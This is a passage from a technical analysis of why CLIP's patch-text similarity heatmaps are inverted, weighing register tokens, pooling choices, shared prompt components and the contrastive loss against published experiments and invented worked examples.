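
A comparison between patches and the class token makes sense only if the class token gets its content from the patches. Lappe and Giese tested this in DINOv2 models with registers. They split what the class token collects in the last attention step into two sums,

$$o = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

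where $a$ is the attention weight and $v$ the value vector of each token. Then they removed one sum at a time and checked how well the other reproduced the full output.

In the small and base models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the large and giant models, the class token gave more attention to the registers than to the patches, and a classifier trained on the full output did badly on the patch part alone. For one picture in the giant model, the cosine between the patch part and the full output was −0.0092, so the two were nearly perpendicular. The attention map for that picture looked clean but showed almost nothing about how the model formed the image vector.

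This can happen without registers. In the giant model without them, the class token's residual connection carries an almost finished image vector into the last layer, and the patches add only small corrections.

Lappe and Giese didn't test CLIP. If a large CLIP model with registers behaved the same way, a cleaner attention heatmap could explain the score less well. The separation could also lower Point-in-Box, since the class token would have less in common with any patch. That probably isn't why OpenCLIP's Point-in-Box fell, because the effect was absent at base size, which Shi and colleagues used for most of their analysis.

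### A few bright spots or a whole bright field

Global tokens explain noisy spots well because they are few, sit in uniform areas far from the object, and hold information unrelated to their own patches. An inverted map is a different fault, and a rough calculation shows how much a few tokens can contribute to it.

A ViT-B/16 map has 196 patches, of which about 141 are background if the object covers 28% of the picture, as in ImageNet-S50. If ten background patches are global tokens at the top of the scale and every other patch, on or off the object, is at the bottom, the background averages 10/141, or 0.07, and the mean score contrast (mSC) is −7%. With four global tokens, 2% of the patches, the mSC is −3%. Reaching the measured ImageNet-S50 average of −18.84% would take about 27 global tokens. A map with these extreme scores would also be blue with a few red dots, not a red field with a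 blue horse.

Global tokens could still have a wider effect by changing the other patches. Bai and colleagues observed that ordinary patches attend too much to global tokens, which attend to prominent objects and to each other. This resembles the swap from the last section, except that only the few global tokens collect content from the horse. The rest of the field would turn bright only if ordinary grass patches drew more horse content from the global tokens than the horse's patches did.

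The value-value experiment shows that global tokens alone don't invert a heatmap. Any global tokens from the earlier layers still entered the last layer, yet the mSC turned positive. They could contribute only in combination with the normal last layer. A direct test would compare the mSC of text heatmaps from one CLIP model with and without a register added after training, but none of these studies does this.

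CLIP's ResNets are harder to explain by global tokens, because they also produce inverted maps even though Shi and colleagues list the CLIP ResNet as free of high norms.

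## Does pooling all patches into one image vector cause it?

Any cause that also explains the inversion in ResNets must be something both network types share. Both reduce all their patch vectors to one image vector, a step called pooling. Li and colleagues blamed pooling in the 2022 paper that first described the inversion.

CLIP's pooling is a kind of weighted average in both designs. Li and colleagues propose that this averaging moves features from the object to the background and vice versa, which they call "semantic shift". Since training matches the text with the pooled vector, the text would end up close to the background patches. Their remedy, ECLIP (Explainable CLIP), uses max pooling, which keeps only the highest value across patches in each channel.

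### Counting the channels that switch sides

For each of the 512 channels in the shared space of ViT-B/16, Li and colleagues found the patch whose value is closest to the max-pooled value and the patch whose value is closest to the result of CLIP's own pooling. If one patch lies on the object and the other on the background, the channel has shifted between object and background. They used max pooling as the reference because it located objects best in their tests.

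The example below has three invented channels for a picture with one horse patch and three grass patches, and it uses a plain average instead of CLIP's pooling.

| Channel | Horse | Grass 1 | Grass 2 | Grass 3 | Patch with the maximum | Average | Patch closest to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Horse | 0.40 | Grass 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Grass 1 | 0.43 | Horse |
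| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Grass 1 | 0.35 | Grass 2 |

Channel A switches from object to background, channel B switches from background to object, and channel C stays on the grass. Nothing has moved between patches in any of the channels. An average lies between the extremes, so the patch closest to it usually has a middle value, while max pooling always picks the patch with the highest value.

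The table gives the average number of channels of each kind that Li and colleagues counted on VOC 2012.

| Object size | Background to object | Object to background | No switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 78.0 | 45.2 | 388.7 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 111.8 | 136.5 | 263.7 |
| Above 0.75 | 44.7 | 97.0 | 370.3 |
| All sizes | 78.8 | 114.7 | 318.5 |

For mid-sized objects, 248.3 of the 512 channels switch, almost half. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that semantic shift is widespread and explains the inversion, but they give no figure for how many channels would switch by chance. If the object covers a share $p$ of the picture and both patches land at random, the expected number is

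$$512 \times 2p(1-p)$$

This gives 192 when the object covers a quarter or three quarters of the picture, and 256 when it covers half. The measured count of 248.3 falls within that range, so it may only mean that the two patches are largely unrelated.

The direction of the switches is also a problem. For small objects, more channels switch from background to object than the reverse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if features moved from the object to the background. The row for all sizes shows the expected direction, but it is hard to reconcile with the other three rows. It equals their weighted average only if about 3% of the cases have small objects, whereas the overlap scores suggest that VOC objects cover about 17% of a picture on average. "Size" may therefore mean something other than the share of the image that the object covers, in which case the chance calculation would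 change too.

Ordinary ResNet classifiers are a counterexample, since they also use plain averaging but their class activation maps usually highlight the object. Li and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty but did not explain why CLIP would be more sensitive to pooling than a model trained on images alone.

### A better encoder with the same fault

Before settling on pooling as the cause, Li and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image encoder was just bad at locating objects. They initialised the encoder with the weights of DINO, whose attention maps follow objects much more closely. The attention improved, but the similarity map still highlighted the background, so they concluded that encoder quality isn't the key factor.

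The paper shows this result only in pictures, but *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from a similar experiment. The model used a frozen DINO encoder, pooled with the class token, and was trained to match captions. It classified 39.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but its segmentation of VOC reached an mIoU of only 3.4. Training the encoder as well raised the mIoU to only 4.0.

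The attention map and the similarity map can disagree like this because the attention map shows which patches the class token takes its content from, while the similarity map uses the patches' own output vectors, which training never compared with text.

### Three kinds of pooling on a frozen CLIP

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues froze CLIP ViT-B/16 and trained only a new image projection and a new text projection. They used Google's Conceptual Captions, which has about 3 million image-caption pairs, compared with the 400 million that OpenAI used. The runs differed only in how they pooled the image features. The scores below are percentages, probably on VOC 2012, because the 26.16 in the last row also appears as the VOC score in the paper's main results.

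| Pooling during training | Best-threshold mIoU | mSC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (baseline) | 17.90 | −13.86 |
| Average | 19.14 | −4.11 |
| Max | 35.45 | 16.67 |
| Max, with a mask from MoCo v3 | 44.70 | 25.03 |
| Max, with a mask from DINO | 45.52 | 26.16 |

The encoder is frozen, so all five maps use the same patch tokens and differ only in their projections. The final patch tokens must therefore contain enough information to separate the object from the background, and a matrix can extract it with the right sign. Multiplying CLIP's existing image projection by −1 would negate every cosine and produce exactly the flipped map. On VOC, the flipped map from the same model has an mIoU of 36.32 and an mSC of 18.56, slightly better than max pooling without a mask.

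The average-pooling row is interesting for another reason. Let $F_j$ be the frozen token of patch $j$, $\hat\phi$ the new image projection and $t$ the text vector. Before normalisation, the match between the pooled vector and the text is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j F_j\hat\phi\Big)\cdot t \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \big(F_j\hat\phi\cdot t\big)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the patch scores, so here the heatmap is a breakdown of the image score, unlike in the original CLIP. The map is still slightly inverted, with an mSC of −4.11. Training can raise the average by raising any patch's score. If the last attention layer has already spread information about the horse into the grass patches, raising their scores works as well as raising those of the horse patches.

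The masks in the last two rows come from a separate network. Li and colleagues took the last-layer attention of DINO or MoCo v3, another network trained on pictures alone, and averaged it over the heads. They then multiplied the patch tokens $F$ by the resulting map $A$ before taking the maximum in each channel:

$$F_{mc} = \max_j\,(F \odot A)$$

The mask was used only in training, not when drawing the heatmaps. It adds about 9.5 points of mSC, but a different model supplies the object's location, so the gain is weak evidence about whether CLIP's own pooling is at fault.

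With the DINO mask, ECLIP had positive contrasts for all five OpenAI models on all three collections, ranging from 17.77 to 35.94. It wasn't always better than flipping the map. For ViT-B/16 on COCO, ECLIP scored 17.77 and the flipped map scored 22.30.

### Training new models with different pooling

Ranasinghe and colleagues at Apple trained the whole model with different pooling methods. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, taken from DINO for images and a sentence encoder for texts. They trained on 12 million image-text pairs and again on 134 million. The scores are ImageNet accuracy and VOC segmentation mIoU, both in percent.

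| Pooling | ImageNet, 12M pairs | VOC, 12M pairs | ImageNet, 134M pairs | VOC, 134M pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 42.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Average | 44.0 | 11.6 | 60.0 | 17.9 |
| Class token | 46.0 | 4.0 | 60.2 | 4.1 |

The three models trained on the larger set classify almost equally well, but only the one with max pooling can locate objects. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest this is because average pooling spreads each training correction equally over all patches, while max pooling applies a channel's correction only to the patch with the highest value in that channel. Over many pictures with horses in different places, the simplest way to match the word "horse" is then to adjust the patches on the horse. This hypothesis is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the scores.

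Max pooling alone isn't enough, though. It reached 32.9 on VOC when the image encoder started from random weights, and 23.5 when the text encoder did too. Starting the image encoder from a network trained on ImageNet labels gave 22.5, even though that model classified best. Part of the 50.8 therefore comes from DINO, whose patches already separate objects well, and max pooling largely preserves that separation. The paper also lists a class-token model trained from random weights at 17.5, which would mean that max pooling adds only 6 points without pretraining. That comparison is uncertain because the model has the same ImageNet accuracy (46.0) as the pretrained class-token model, so one of them may be misdescribed.

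Shi and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on newly trained OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 models. Their method, LazyStrike, averages only the $K$ most "stable" patches in each channel. To find them, they smooth each patch's vector along its channels with a Fourier filter and check how much each value changes. A value counts as stable if it is large after smoothing and close to its original value. They assume that such values tend to come from the object. With $K = 196$, the method averages every patch.

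| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy | VOC mIoU | COCO mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Max | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| 1 patch per channel | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| 49 patches per channel | 55.8 | 75.8 | 18.5 |
| 98 patches per channel | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |
| All 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

Averaging half of the patches works as well as any method in the table, while averaging all of them fails almost as badly as attention pooling. This is hard to reconcile with semantic shift, which blames "average-like" operations in general. An object that covers 28% of the picture fills about 55 patches, so an average over 98 includes at least 43 background patches in every channel. Some background in the pool evidently does no harm. The result seems to depend on whether training can leave patches out.

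The last row also rules out the simple explanation that the maps are inverted only because CLIP's loss ignores the final patch tokens. With $K = 196$, every final patch token contributes to the image vector and is corrected during training, yet the patches still segment badly. The average would be right even if every patch, on or off the horse, carried the same summary of the whole picture. Ranasinghe and colleagues saw something like this in ordinary CLIP, which tended to label every location in a picture with the central object. Such a model would have flat maps for "horse", which would agree with the weak −4.11 that Li and colleagues measured for average pooling.

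Shi and colleagues' table shows a 65-point gain on VOC, but its attention-pooling baseline scores only 10.7. The plain CLIP in their main comparison scores 49.0 and rises to 75.0 with LazyStrike, so the improvement over a well-trained model is 26 points, assuming that both tables use the same version of VOC. Segmentation scores also don't measure inversion, for the reasons given earlier. Point-in-Box is a closer measure, and LazyStrike raised it from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP's transformer, near the 53.9 of the CLIP ResNet.

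The same pattern appears in a model trained without text. Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet labels and measured how often it located an object in VOC 2012. Averaging all 49 patches gave a score of 30.3, and averaging 7 per channel gave 37.6. Classification accuracy was almost the same (64.9 and 64.8). Selective pooling seems to help transformers in general, so it doesn't explain what is special about CLIP.

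Li and colleagues had assumed that max pooling would spoil classification, so ECLIP trains extra projections and leaves the original model unchanged. In the newer experiments, max pooling lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 4 points. Weers, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale*, also found attention pooling to be a weak default at small scale. With 11.3 million training pairs, adding an image-reconstruction task improved ImageNet accuracy by about 6 points under the usual pooling but only about 1 point under a different pooling, because changing the pooling alone gave most of the same benefit.

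### What pooling does in the CLIP that people use

All of these experiments train something, either the projections or the whole model. They show that the choice of pooling decides which patches training aligns with the text. They don't show that the pooling step distorts the heatmap of a finished CLIP, and in a vision transformer it can't, because the final patch tokens take nothing from the class token's last attention step. Someone could replace the class token's last attention step with max pooling after training, and the similarity map would stay the same down to the last pixel. Pooling can have caused the inversion only indirectly, through the weights that training produced. (In a CLIP ResNet the two are harder to separate, because grid cells reach the shared space through the matrices of the pooling layer itself.)

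By 2023, Li and colleagues blamed query-key attention instead of pooling. In their second paper, they grouped ECLIP with methods that need extra training and therefore don't explain the original model. The change was reasonable, since changing the last layer's attention rule without any training had changed the mSC more than max pooling did with training on 3 million captions.

Two other experiments test pooling in released models without training anything. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2022) draws Grad-CAM maps from ViT-B/16, starting either from the class token's score or from a score computed with the average of the patch tokens. The maps from the average were better, with an overlap score of 58.6 compared with 43.8 for the class token. If averaging moved features off the object, those maps should have been worse.

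The averaged patch tokens are the same ones that give inverted similarity maps, but Grad-CAM traces the score back to the tokens that entered an earlier layer. If a grass patch matches "horse" because it collected content from the horse, its gradient leads back to the horse, which could explain this result. This explanation is an inference. The comparison is also limited, because the pipeline gives CLIP 25 background words such as "grass" and "sky" and works quite differently from the Grad-CAM maps that Li and colleagues tested.

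A more direct test came in July 2026, when Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, separated what each patch contributes to the pooled vector. In the last attention step, the class token's new content is a sum over patches and heads, so one can take out the part that belongs to patch $j$ and send it through CLIP's projection $W$:

$$C_j = W\Big(\sum_h a_j^{h}\, v_j^{h}\Big)$$

Here $a_j^h$ is the attention weight from the class token to patch $j$ in head $h$, and $v_j^h$ is the patch's value vector after multiplication by the layer's output matrix. Comparing $C_j$ with the text vector shows which parts of the image made the pooled vector match the text.

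The researchers compared this with other vectors from the same block on COCO images. "Hit rate" is the percentage of cases in which the highest-scoring patch lies in the object's box. "Gap" is the average score inside the box minus the average outside, so a negative gap means an inverted map.

| Vector compared with the text | Hit rate, ViT-B/16 | Gap, ViT-B/16 | Hit rate, ViT-L/14 | Gap, ViT-L/14 |
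|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's contribution to the class token | 65.7 | 0.275 | 68.9 | 0.287 |
| Patch token entering the last block | 15.7 | −0.013 | 12.2 | −0.014 |
| Value vector | 21.8 | 0.000 | 26.4 | 0.005 |
| Output of the attention step | 48.9 | 0.091 | 55.5 | 0.111 |
| Attention output plus residual connection | 19.2 | −0.043 | 13.8 | −0.048 |
| Final patch token | 19.9 | −0.042 | 14.0 | −0.048 |

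The first row is the strongest evidence against semantic shift as a description of the finished model. The class token's match with "horse" comes mostly from patches on the horse, even though the final patch tokens in the same network are inverted. So pooling draws on roughly the right patches, and the inversion is in vectors that pooling never uses.

The lower rows also include results for the last attention layer that don't entirely fit the attention explanation. The output of the original query-key attention has a positive gap, and the gap turns negative when the block adds the residual connection. Liu and colleagues replaced the MLP's output at every patch with the same average, and the gap for ViT-B/16 was still negative, at −0.046, which ruled out the MLP as the main cause. In transformers, the residual connection therefore seems to do more than add noise.

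The sum can have a lower gap than either of its parts because the vectors are scaled to length 1. In an invented example, suppose the horse's attention output has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the text, and the grass's has length 3 and a cosine of 0.2. Add to each a residual vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to both the text and the attention output. The horse's cosine falls to about 0.03 and the grass's to about 0.06, so the grass is now brighter. *TraceCLIP* doesn't report the lengths that would confirm this effect.

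The value-vector row is less informative than it appears. A gap of zero would suggest that the unmixed values don't distinguish the object from the background at all, but MaskCLIP segments well using them. The description of this readout doesn't mention the layer's output matrix, which MaskCLIP applies and the contributions include. If the readout omitted that matrix, the projection received vectors of a kind it wasn't trained on, so the zero is weak evidence about the values.

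*TraceCLIP* covers only vision transformers, but the same test would be easy to run on CLIP's ResNets. Their attention pooling lacks the residual connection, so the cause of their inverted maps must be at least partly different.

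## Do features shared by all text prompts cause it?

The explanations so far concern the image encoder's patch vectors, but a heatmap also depends on a text vector. CLIP's maps for different words often look too similar. For the photograph of the horse, the maps for "horse", "sheep" and "car" might all have the same bright spot in the sky. Li and colleagues attribute this to "redundant features", which add about the same amount to a patch's score for every prompt.

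They blame this shared prompt component for the noisy spots and blame attention for the inversion. But it could cause an inversion too. If the shared part is larger on the field than on the horse, the field will be bright for "horse", "sheep" and "car" alike. To see this, write $x_j$ for the normalised vector of patch $j$, $t$ for the text vector of the prompt and $\bar t$ for the average text vector over many prompts. Then

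$$x_j\cdot t \;=\; x_j\cdot\bar t \;+\; x_j\cdot(t-\bar t)$$

The first term is the same for every prompt, and the second is specific to the prompt. We want to know which of the two is inverted.

### The map for an empty text

Li and colleagues gave the text encoder an empty text, with only the start and end markers. This text names no object, so any bright areas in its heatmap can't come from a category. In their example images, the bright areas were largely in the same places as in the heatmaps for real labels.

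They also measured the resemblance on PASCAL Context with the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two maps. They compared each label's map with the empty-text map and with an all-zero map. In their bar chart, the label maps' distance to the empty-text map is small compared with their distance to the all-zero map.

However, the blank map is a weak baseline. Two maps filled with unrelated random values between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, while each differs from a blank map by a half, so even unrelated maps would look alike in this comparison. Comparing each map with the map of a different picture would have been a stricter test. The pictures suggest that a shared component exists, but the distances are weak evidence of its size.

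### How the subtraction works

CLIP Surgery, which also changes the network's attention rule, estimates the shared component and removes it. Let $t_k$ be the normalised vector of prompt $k$ out of $K$ prompts, and $c$ the normalised vector of the whole image.

1. Multiply each patch vector by each text vector channel by channel, $m_{jk} = x_j \odot t_k$. The 512 products in $m_{jk}$ add up to the cosine.
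2. Give each prompt a weight that depends on how well it matches the whole image:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{\tau\, c\cdot t_k}}{\sum_l e^{\tau\, c\cdot t_l}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{s_k}{\frac1K\sum_l s_l}$$

3. Average the products over the prompts, using these weights: $r_j = \frac1K\sum_k w_k\, m_{jk}$. This is the estimate of the shared component at patch $j$.
4. Subtract it and add up the channels: $S_{jk} = \sum_{\text{channels}} (m_{jk} - r_j)$. The scores $S_{jk}$ then go through the usual reshaping, enlargement and rescaling.

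The weights are included because categories that are obvious in the picture add more noise to the other maps. In practice, they have little effect. Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2, so two prompts with image cosines of 0.27 and 0.22 get weights of 1.05 and 0.95. Varying $\tau$ between 1 and 10 changed the mSC on COCO by only 0.12 points.

The channels don't matter for the result either. Addition can come before subtraction, which gives

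$$S_{jk} = x_j\cdot\Big(t_k - \frac1K\sum_l w_l\,t_l\Big)$$

This is the prompt-specific term from the start of the section, with $\bar t$ as a weighted average. The method subtracts $\bar t$ from each text vector and leaves the patch vectors unchanged.

Here is an invented example with a dog on grass, two prompts and equal weights.

| Patch | "dog" | "grass" | Mean | "dog" after subtraction | "grass" after subtraction |
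|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.185 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| Grass | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.245 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

The raw "dog" map peaks on the grass, and the corrected one peaks on the dog. Each patch keeps its best label, because the method subtracts the same number from both of its scores. (With weights of 1.05 and 0.95, the corrected "dog" scores would be +0.014 and −0.005.)

The subtraction can only bring out differences between prompts that are already present in each patch's scores. Suppose the dog patch scored 0.20 for "dog" and 0.21 for "grass", and the grass patch scored 0.24 for "dog" and 0.22 for "grass". After subtraction, the "dog" scores would be −0.005 on the dog and +0.010 on the grass, so the map would still be inverted. Wang and colleagues show an example of this in a flamingo picture, where CLIP labelled the bird as water and the water as flamingo.

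### The inversion survives the subtraction

Li and colleagues tested the subtraction on its own with ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context. The 2025 journal version of the CLIP Surgery paper includes this result, but the 2023 preprint does not. All figures are percentages.

| Change to the network | mSC | Best-threshold mIoU | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.73 | 15.76 | 7.70 |
| Subtraction only | −18.20 | 15.86 | 9.53 |
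| Attention change only | 31.15 | 43.47 | 27.52 |
| Both | 34.32 | 46.28 | 29.3 |

Subtraction alone made the inversion slightly worse. If a shared component were the main cause, removing it should have raised the mSC to zero or above. The prompt-specific part must therefore be inverted too, at least in this model on this collection.

After the attention change, the subtraction adds 3.17 points, compared with almost 48 for the attention change itself. The last column helps explain why the subtraction's effect depends on the attention change. In the original network, patches mostly match the wrong labels, so the subtraction has few correct matches to make clearer. Once the attention change has corrected many of these matches, removing the shared part makes them easier to see.

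However, the segmentation score in the last column rises by almost 2 points with the subtraction. This is odd, because segmentation gives each patch its best label, and the paper explains that the subtraction can't change which label is best. Possibly the pipeline rescales each prompt's map to between 0 and 1 before it compares labels, which would change the ranking.

PASCAL Context is also the dataset where a shared component is least likely to produce a negative mSC, because its labels include grass and sky. The test is therefore weaker evidence about VOC, where all the categories are objects. For ViT-B/16 the two datasets differ by only 3 points, so this effect is probably small. For ResNet-50 they differ by 14 points, so a shared component could matter more there. A subtraction-only test on a ResNet with VOC would show whether it does.

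### A shared component in the image vector

Li and colleagues also apply the subtraction to the whole-image vector to decide which categories a picture contains. Mean average precision on PASCAL Context rises from 47.09% to 52.61%. On NUS-Wide, a collection of web images, it rises from 35.58% to 47.19% for ViT-B/16 and from 32.75% to 39.99% for ResNet-50.

This measure compares pictures within one category, so a picture that matches every text well can rank too high. Suppose a picture with a dog scores 0.20 for "dog" and averages 0.17 over all labels, while a picture without a dog scores 0.22 for "dog" and also averages 0.22. Raw cosines rank the picture without a dog higher, but subtracting each picture's average gives it 0 and the dog picture 0.03, which reverses the order.

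This suggests that the image vector also contains a shared component, so the component isn't peculiar to the patch tokens that CLIP discards. But Li and colleagues describe the subtraction as a replacement for CLIP's softmax, which already ignores any amount added equally to all the prompts' scores. If their baseline ranked pictures by softmax probability, some of the gain may instead come from no longer splitting probability among the several correct labels of one picture.

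One reason to expect centring to help CLIP in general is that CLIP's loss rewards a pair's cosine only for being higher than those of the other pairs in the batch. Yifei Zhou (2023) argues in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models* that the plain dot product drops this comparison, and uses the mean vector of a batch of test samples as a stand-in for the missing negatives. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) study models that turn map coordinates into vectors. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, they subtract the mean from their location and text vectors because the two kinds aren't fully aligned. Both papers centre one vector per sample, so neither shows how centring would affect the patch vectors behind a heatmap.

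### Subtracting on the image side

A shared component can also come from the image rather than the prompts. *Annotation-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation for Remote-Sensing Images* (2025) finds that some regions without buildings match the class token strongly, and concludes that whole-image content has leaked into the patches. Its remedy is to subtract the class token, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, from every patch token.

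This sounds like the same idea, but it affects a heatmap differently. With $F_j$ for the patch token, $c$ now for the class token before normalisation, and $t$ for the text vector (leaving out the projection, which is linear),

$$(F_j - \lambda c)\cdot t = F_j\cdot t - \lambda\, c\cdot t$$

For a given prompt, the image-side version subtracts the same amount from every patch's score, so it can't change the order of the patches in a map before normalisation. Any reordering has to come from scaling the new vectors to length 1. Li and colleagues' subtraction removes a different amount at each patch, so it can reorder them directly. The image-side version mostly changes how prompts compare, because a prompt that matches the whole image well loses more. That can help segmentation a lot without correcting an inverted map.

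### Grad-CAM with competing prompts

*CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* makes prompts compete in a gradient map. Ordinary Grad-CAM starts from the score $Y_c$ of one prompt. This version starts from the probability $p_c$ that a softmax over a list of prompts gives to that prompt. Let $g_{ck}$ be the gradient of $Y_c$ for channel $k$, averaged over the grid. The formula for the channel weights then simplifies to

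$$\alpha_{ck} = p_c\Big(g_{ck} - \sum_{l} p_l\, g_{lk}\Big)$$

The bracket again contains the prompt's own value minus a weighted average over all prompts. Suppose a channel responds to water, its gradient is 2 for "boat" and 3 for "water", and both prompts have a probability of 0.5. Ordinary Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of +2 in the "boat" map, so the map highlights the water. With the softmax, the weight is 0.5 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.25, so the channel lowers the score of patches where it is active.

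On the VOC training pictures, the overlap score was 49.4 without the softmax. Applying the softmax across VOC's 20 categories raised it to 53.3, and adding background words such as "water" and "railway" raised it to 58.6. The full list raised the score by 22.8 points for "boat", which CLIP tends to confuse with water, and by 13.7 points for "train", which it confuses with railway.

So comparing prompts corrects some of the misplaced heat. But these maps probably weren't inverted to begin with. They come from the average of the patch tokens, which had already improved them a great deal, and maps that highlight the background instead of the object would be unlikely to score 49.4. The experiment therefore measures confusion between an object and its usual surroundings, and it can't show whether competition between prompts would repair an inverted map.

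*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms that the principle also holds for ordinary classifiers, where starting from the softmax output gives a weighted contrast between classes. It also points out that if an explanation is tested by the target's probability, a method that starts from that probability should obviously win. The overlap scores above avoid this problem because they compare the map with a human outline.

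### The result depends on the other prompts

A raw similarity map depends on one prompt, but after a subtraction or a softmax it depends on every prompt in the list. If "wolf" replaces "grass" in the dog example and scores 0.19 on the dog patch and 0.225 on the grass patch, the corrected "dog" scores become +0.005 on the dog and +0.0075 on the grass. The map again highlights the grass more than the dog, although the image and the model are the same.

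In *Test-time Contrastive Concepts for Open-world Semantic Segmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Wysoczańska, Vobecky and colleagues (2024) measured how much the list of competing prompts matters. They asked for one category at a time and assigned a patch to it if the patch matched that category's prompt better than every competing prompt. The table gives the average overlap in percent for MaskCLIP, which uses the unmixed value vectors of OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Cityscapes contains street scenes, and ADE20K contains varied scenes with labels for nearly every pixel.

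| Competing prompts | VOC | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| "background" | 44.2 | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| "background" and words from a language model | 52.2 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| "background" and words that often share a caption with the category | 53.4 | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| All the labels of the dataset | – | 30.6 | 29.8 |

On Cityscapes, the score doubles from the first row to the last, although the patch vectors stay the same. With only two prompts and equal weights, this test is equivalent to thresholding Li and colleagues' corrected map at zero, so their method has the same dependence.

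The word "background" works poorly as a competing prompt partly because it has no fixed meaning. Wysoczańska and colleagues found that it appears in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images, more often than any of the VOC category names they plotted. The pictures with those captions vary widely, and some may well contain the category the user asks for, such as a tree. Using a longer list of competing words doesn't always help. When they kept words that rarely share a caption with the category, the ADE20K score fell to 18.4, below the score for "background" alone. When they kept words too close in meaning to the category, it fell to 20.9.

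Researchers fit the list of background words to the dataset by hand. *Frozen CLIP* (2024) uses 25 background words for VOC and removes "sign" and "keyboard" for COCO, presumably because COCO's categories include a stop sign and a keyboard. Someone who wants a heatmap for an unfamiliar picture doesn't know in advance which words to remove.

This dependence also changes what the colours mean. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) explicitly compares two descriptions by subtracting one's heatmap from the other's, which highlights areas that one description mentions and the other doesn't. Similarly, after Li and colleagues' subtraction, a bright patch is one that matches "dog" better than it matches the listed prompts on average. It can still match "dog" worse than a blue patch does.

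### One prompt and an empty text

With a single prompt, the softmax gives that prompt a weight of 1, so the formula subtracts the prompt from itself and the score is zero everywhere. Li and colleagues subtract the empty text instead, so the score becomes $x_j\cdot(t - t_{\text{empty}})$. This needs no list of prompts and gives everyone the same baseline. *From What to How* (2025) also uses an empty prompt as the baseline when attaching labels to internal components of CLIP. A component's score for a label is its cosine with the label minus its cosine with the empty prompt, so a negative score means the empty prompt fits better.

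Subtracting the empty text's scores can fail because CLIP gives the empty text a vector like any other, and this vector may not lie near the average of the prompts people use. Suppose the empty text scores 0.18 on the dog patch and 0.21 on the grass patch. Subtracting these from the "dog" scores of 0.20 and 0.24 leaves 0.02 and 0.03, so the map still highlights the grass.

Li and colleagues tested this version with the Segment Anything Model, Meta's network for outlining objects from points. They used the places where the heatmap exceeded 0.8 as object points and an equal number of the lowest places as background points. On PASCAL Context, the overlap was 5.11% both for the plain similarity map and for the map with the empty text subtracted. With the attention change, the overlap was 38.76%, and also subtracting the empty text raised it to 40.71%. The identical figures are a little suspicious,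 since the subtraction should move at least some of the points, but they agree with the mSC result. In the unmodified network, neither the average prompt nor the empty text explains the inversion.

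## Does training on whole images and captions cause it?

The maps stay inverted after subtracting what all prompts share, so the fault isn't in the text vectors alone. Li and colleagues attribute the wrong attention links in CLIP's last layer to a "lack of local supervision". CLIP's training compared whole pictures with whole captions and never showed the network which patches belong together. The paper states this explanation in one sentence and doesn't test it, but writing out what the contrastive loss depends on makes the claim more precise.

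### What the loss leaves free

Number the tokens that enter the last block of ViT-B/16 from 0 to 196, with the class token as 0. In the attention step, token $i$ uses its query $q_i$ to collect $o_i$, a weighted sum of all tokens' value vectors. CLIP computes its image vector from $o_0$ and from the class token that entered the block. Within this block, the loss $L$ therefore depends on the attention step only through $o_0$, and for every patch $i \ge 1$

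$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = 0$$

In the last layer, a patch on the horse could take all of its content from the sky without changing the loss. The table shows which parts of the last block affect the loss and which affect the similarity map.

| Part of the last block | Affects the loss | Affects the similarity map |
|---|---|---|
| Class token's query | yes | no |
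| Patches' keys and values | yes, through the class token's attention | yes |
| Patches' queries | no | yes |
| Content that each patch collects | no | yes |
| Feed-forward output at each patch | no | yes |

All 197 tokens go through the same trained matrices, so the patch outputs aren't random. But training updated the last layer's query matrix using only the class token, which holds a different kind of content from a patch. The matrix was therefore never optimized for patches.

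Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, had to work around this zero gradient. They trained transformers on ImageNet labels and gave the patches, but not the class token, a learnable preference for nearby patches in each attention layer. Under standard training, this preference has little effect in the last block because its parameters there get no gradient.

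CLIP's ResNets have the same gap, because their attention pooling trains only the pooled query.

The loss doesn't constrain where information sits in the earlier blocks either. Patches there do receive gradients, because the class token later uses their keys and values. But $o_0$ is a sum over tokens, so their order doesn't affect it. If a horse patch and a sky patch swapped positions just before the last block, CLIP's score wouldn't change.

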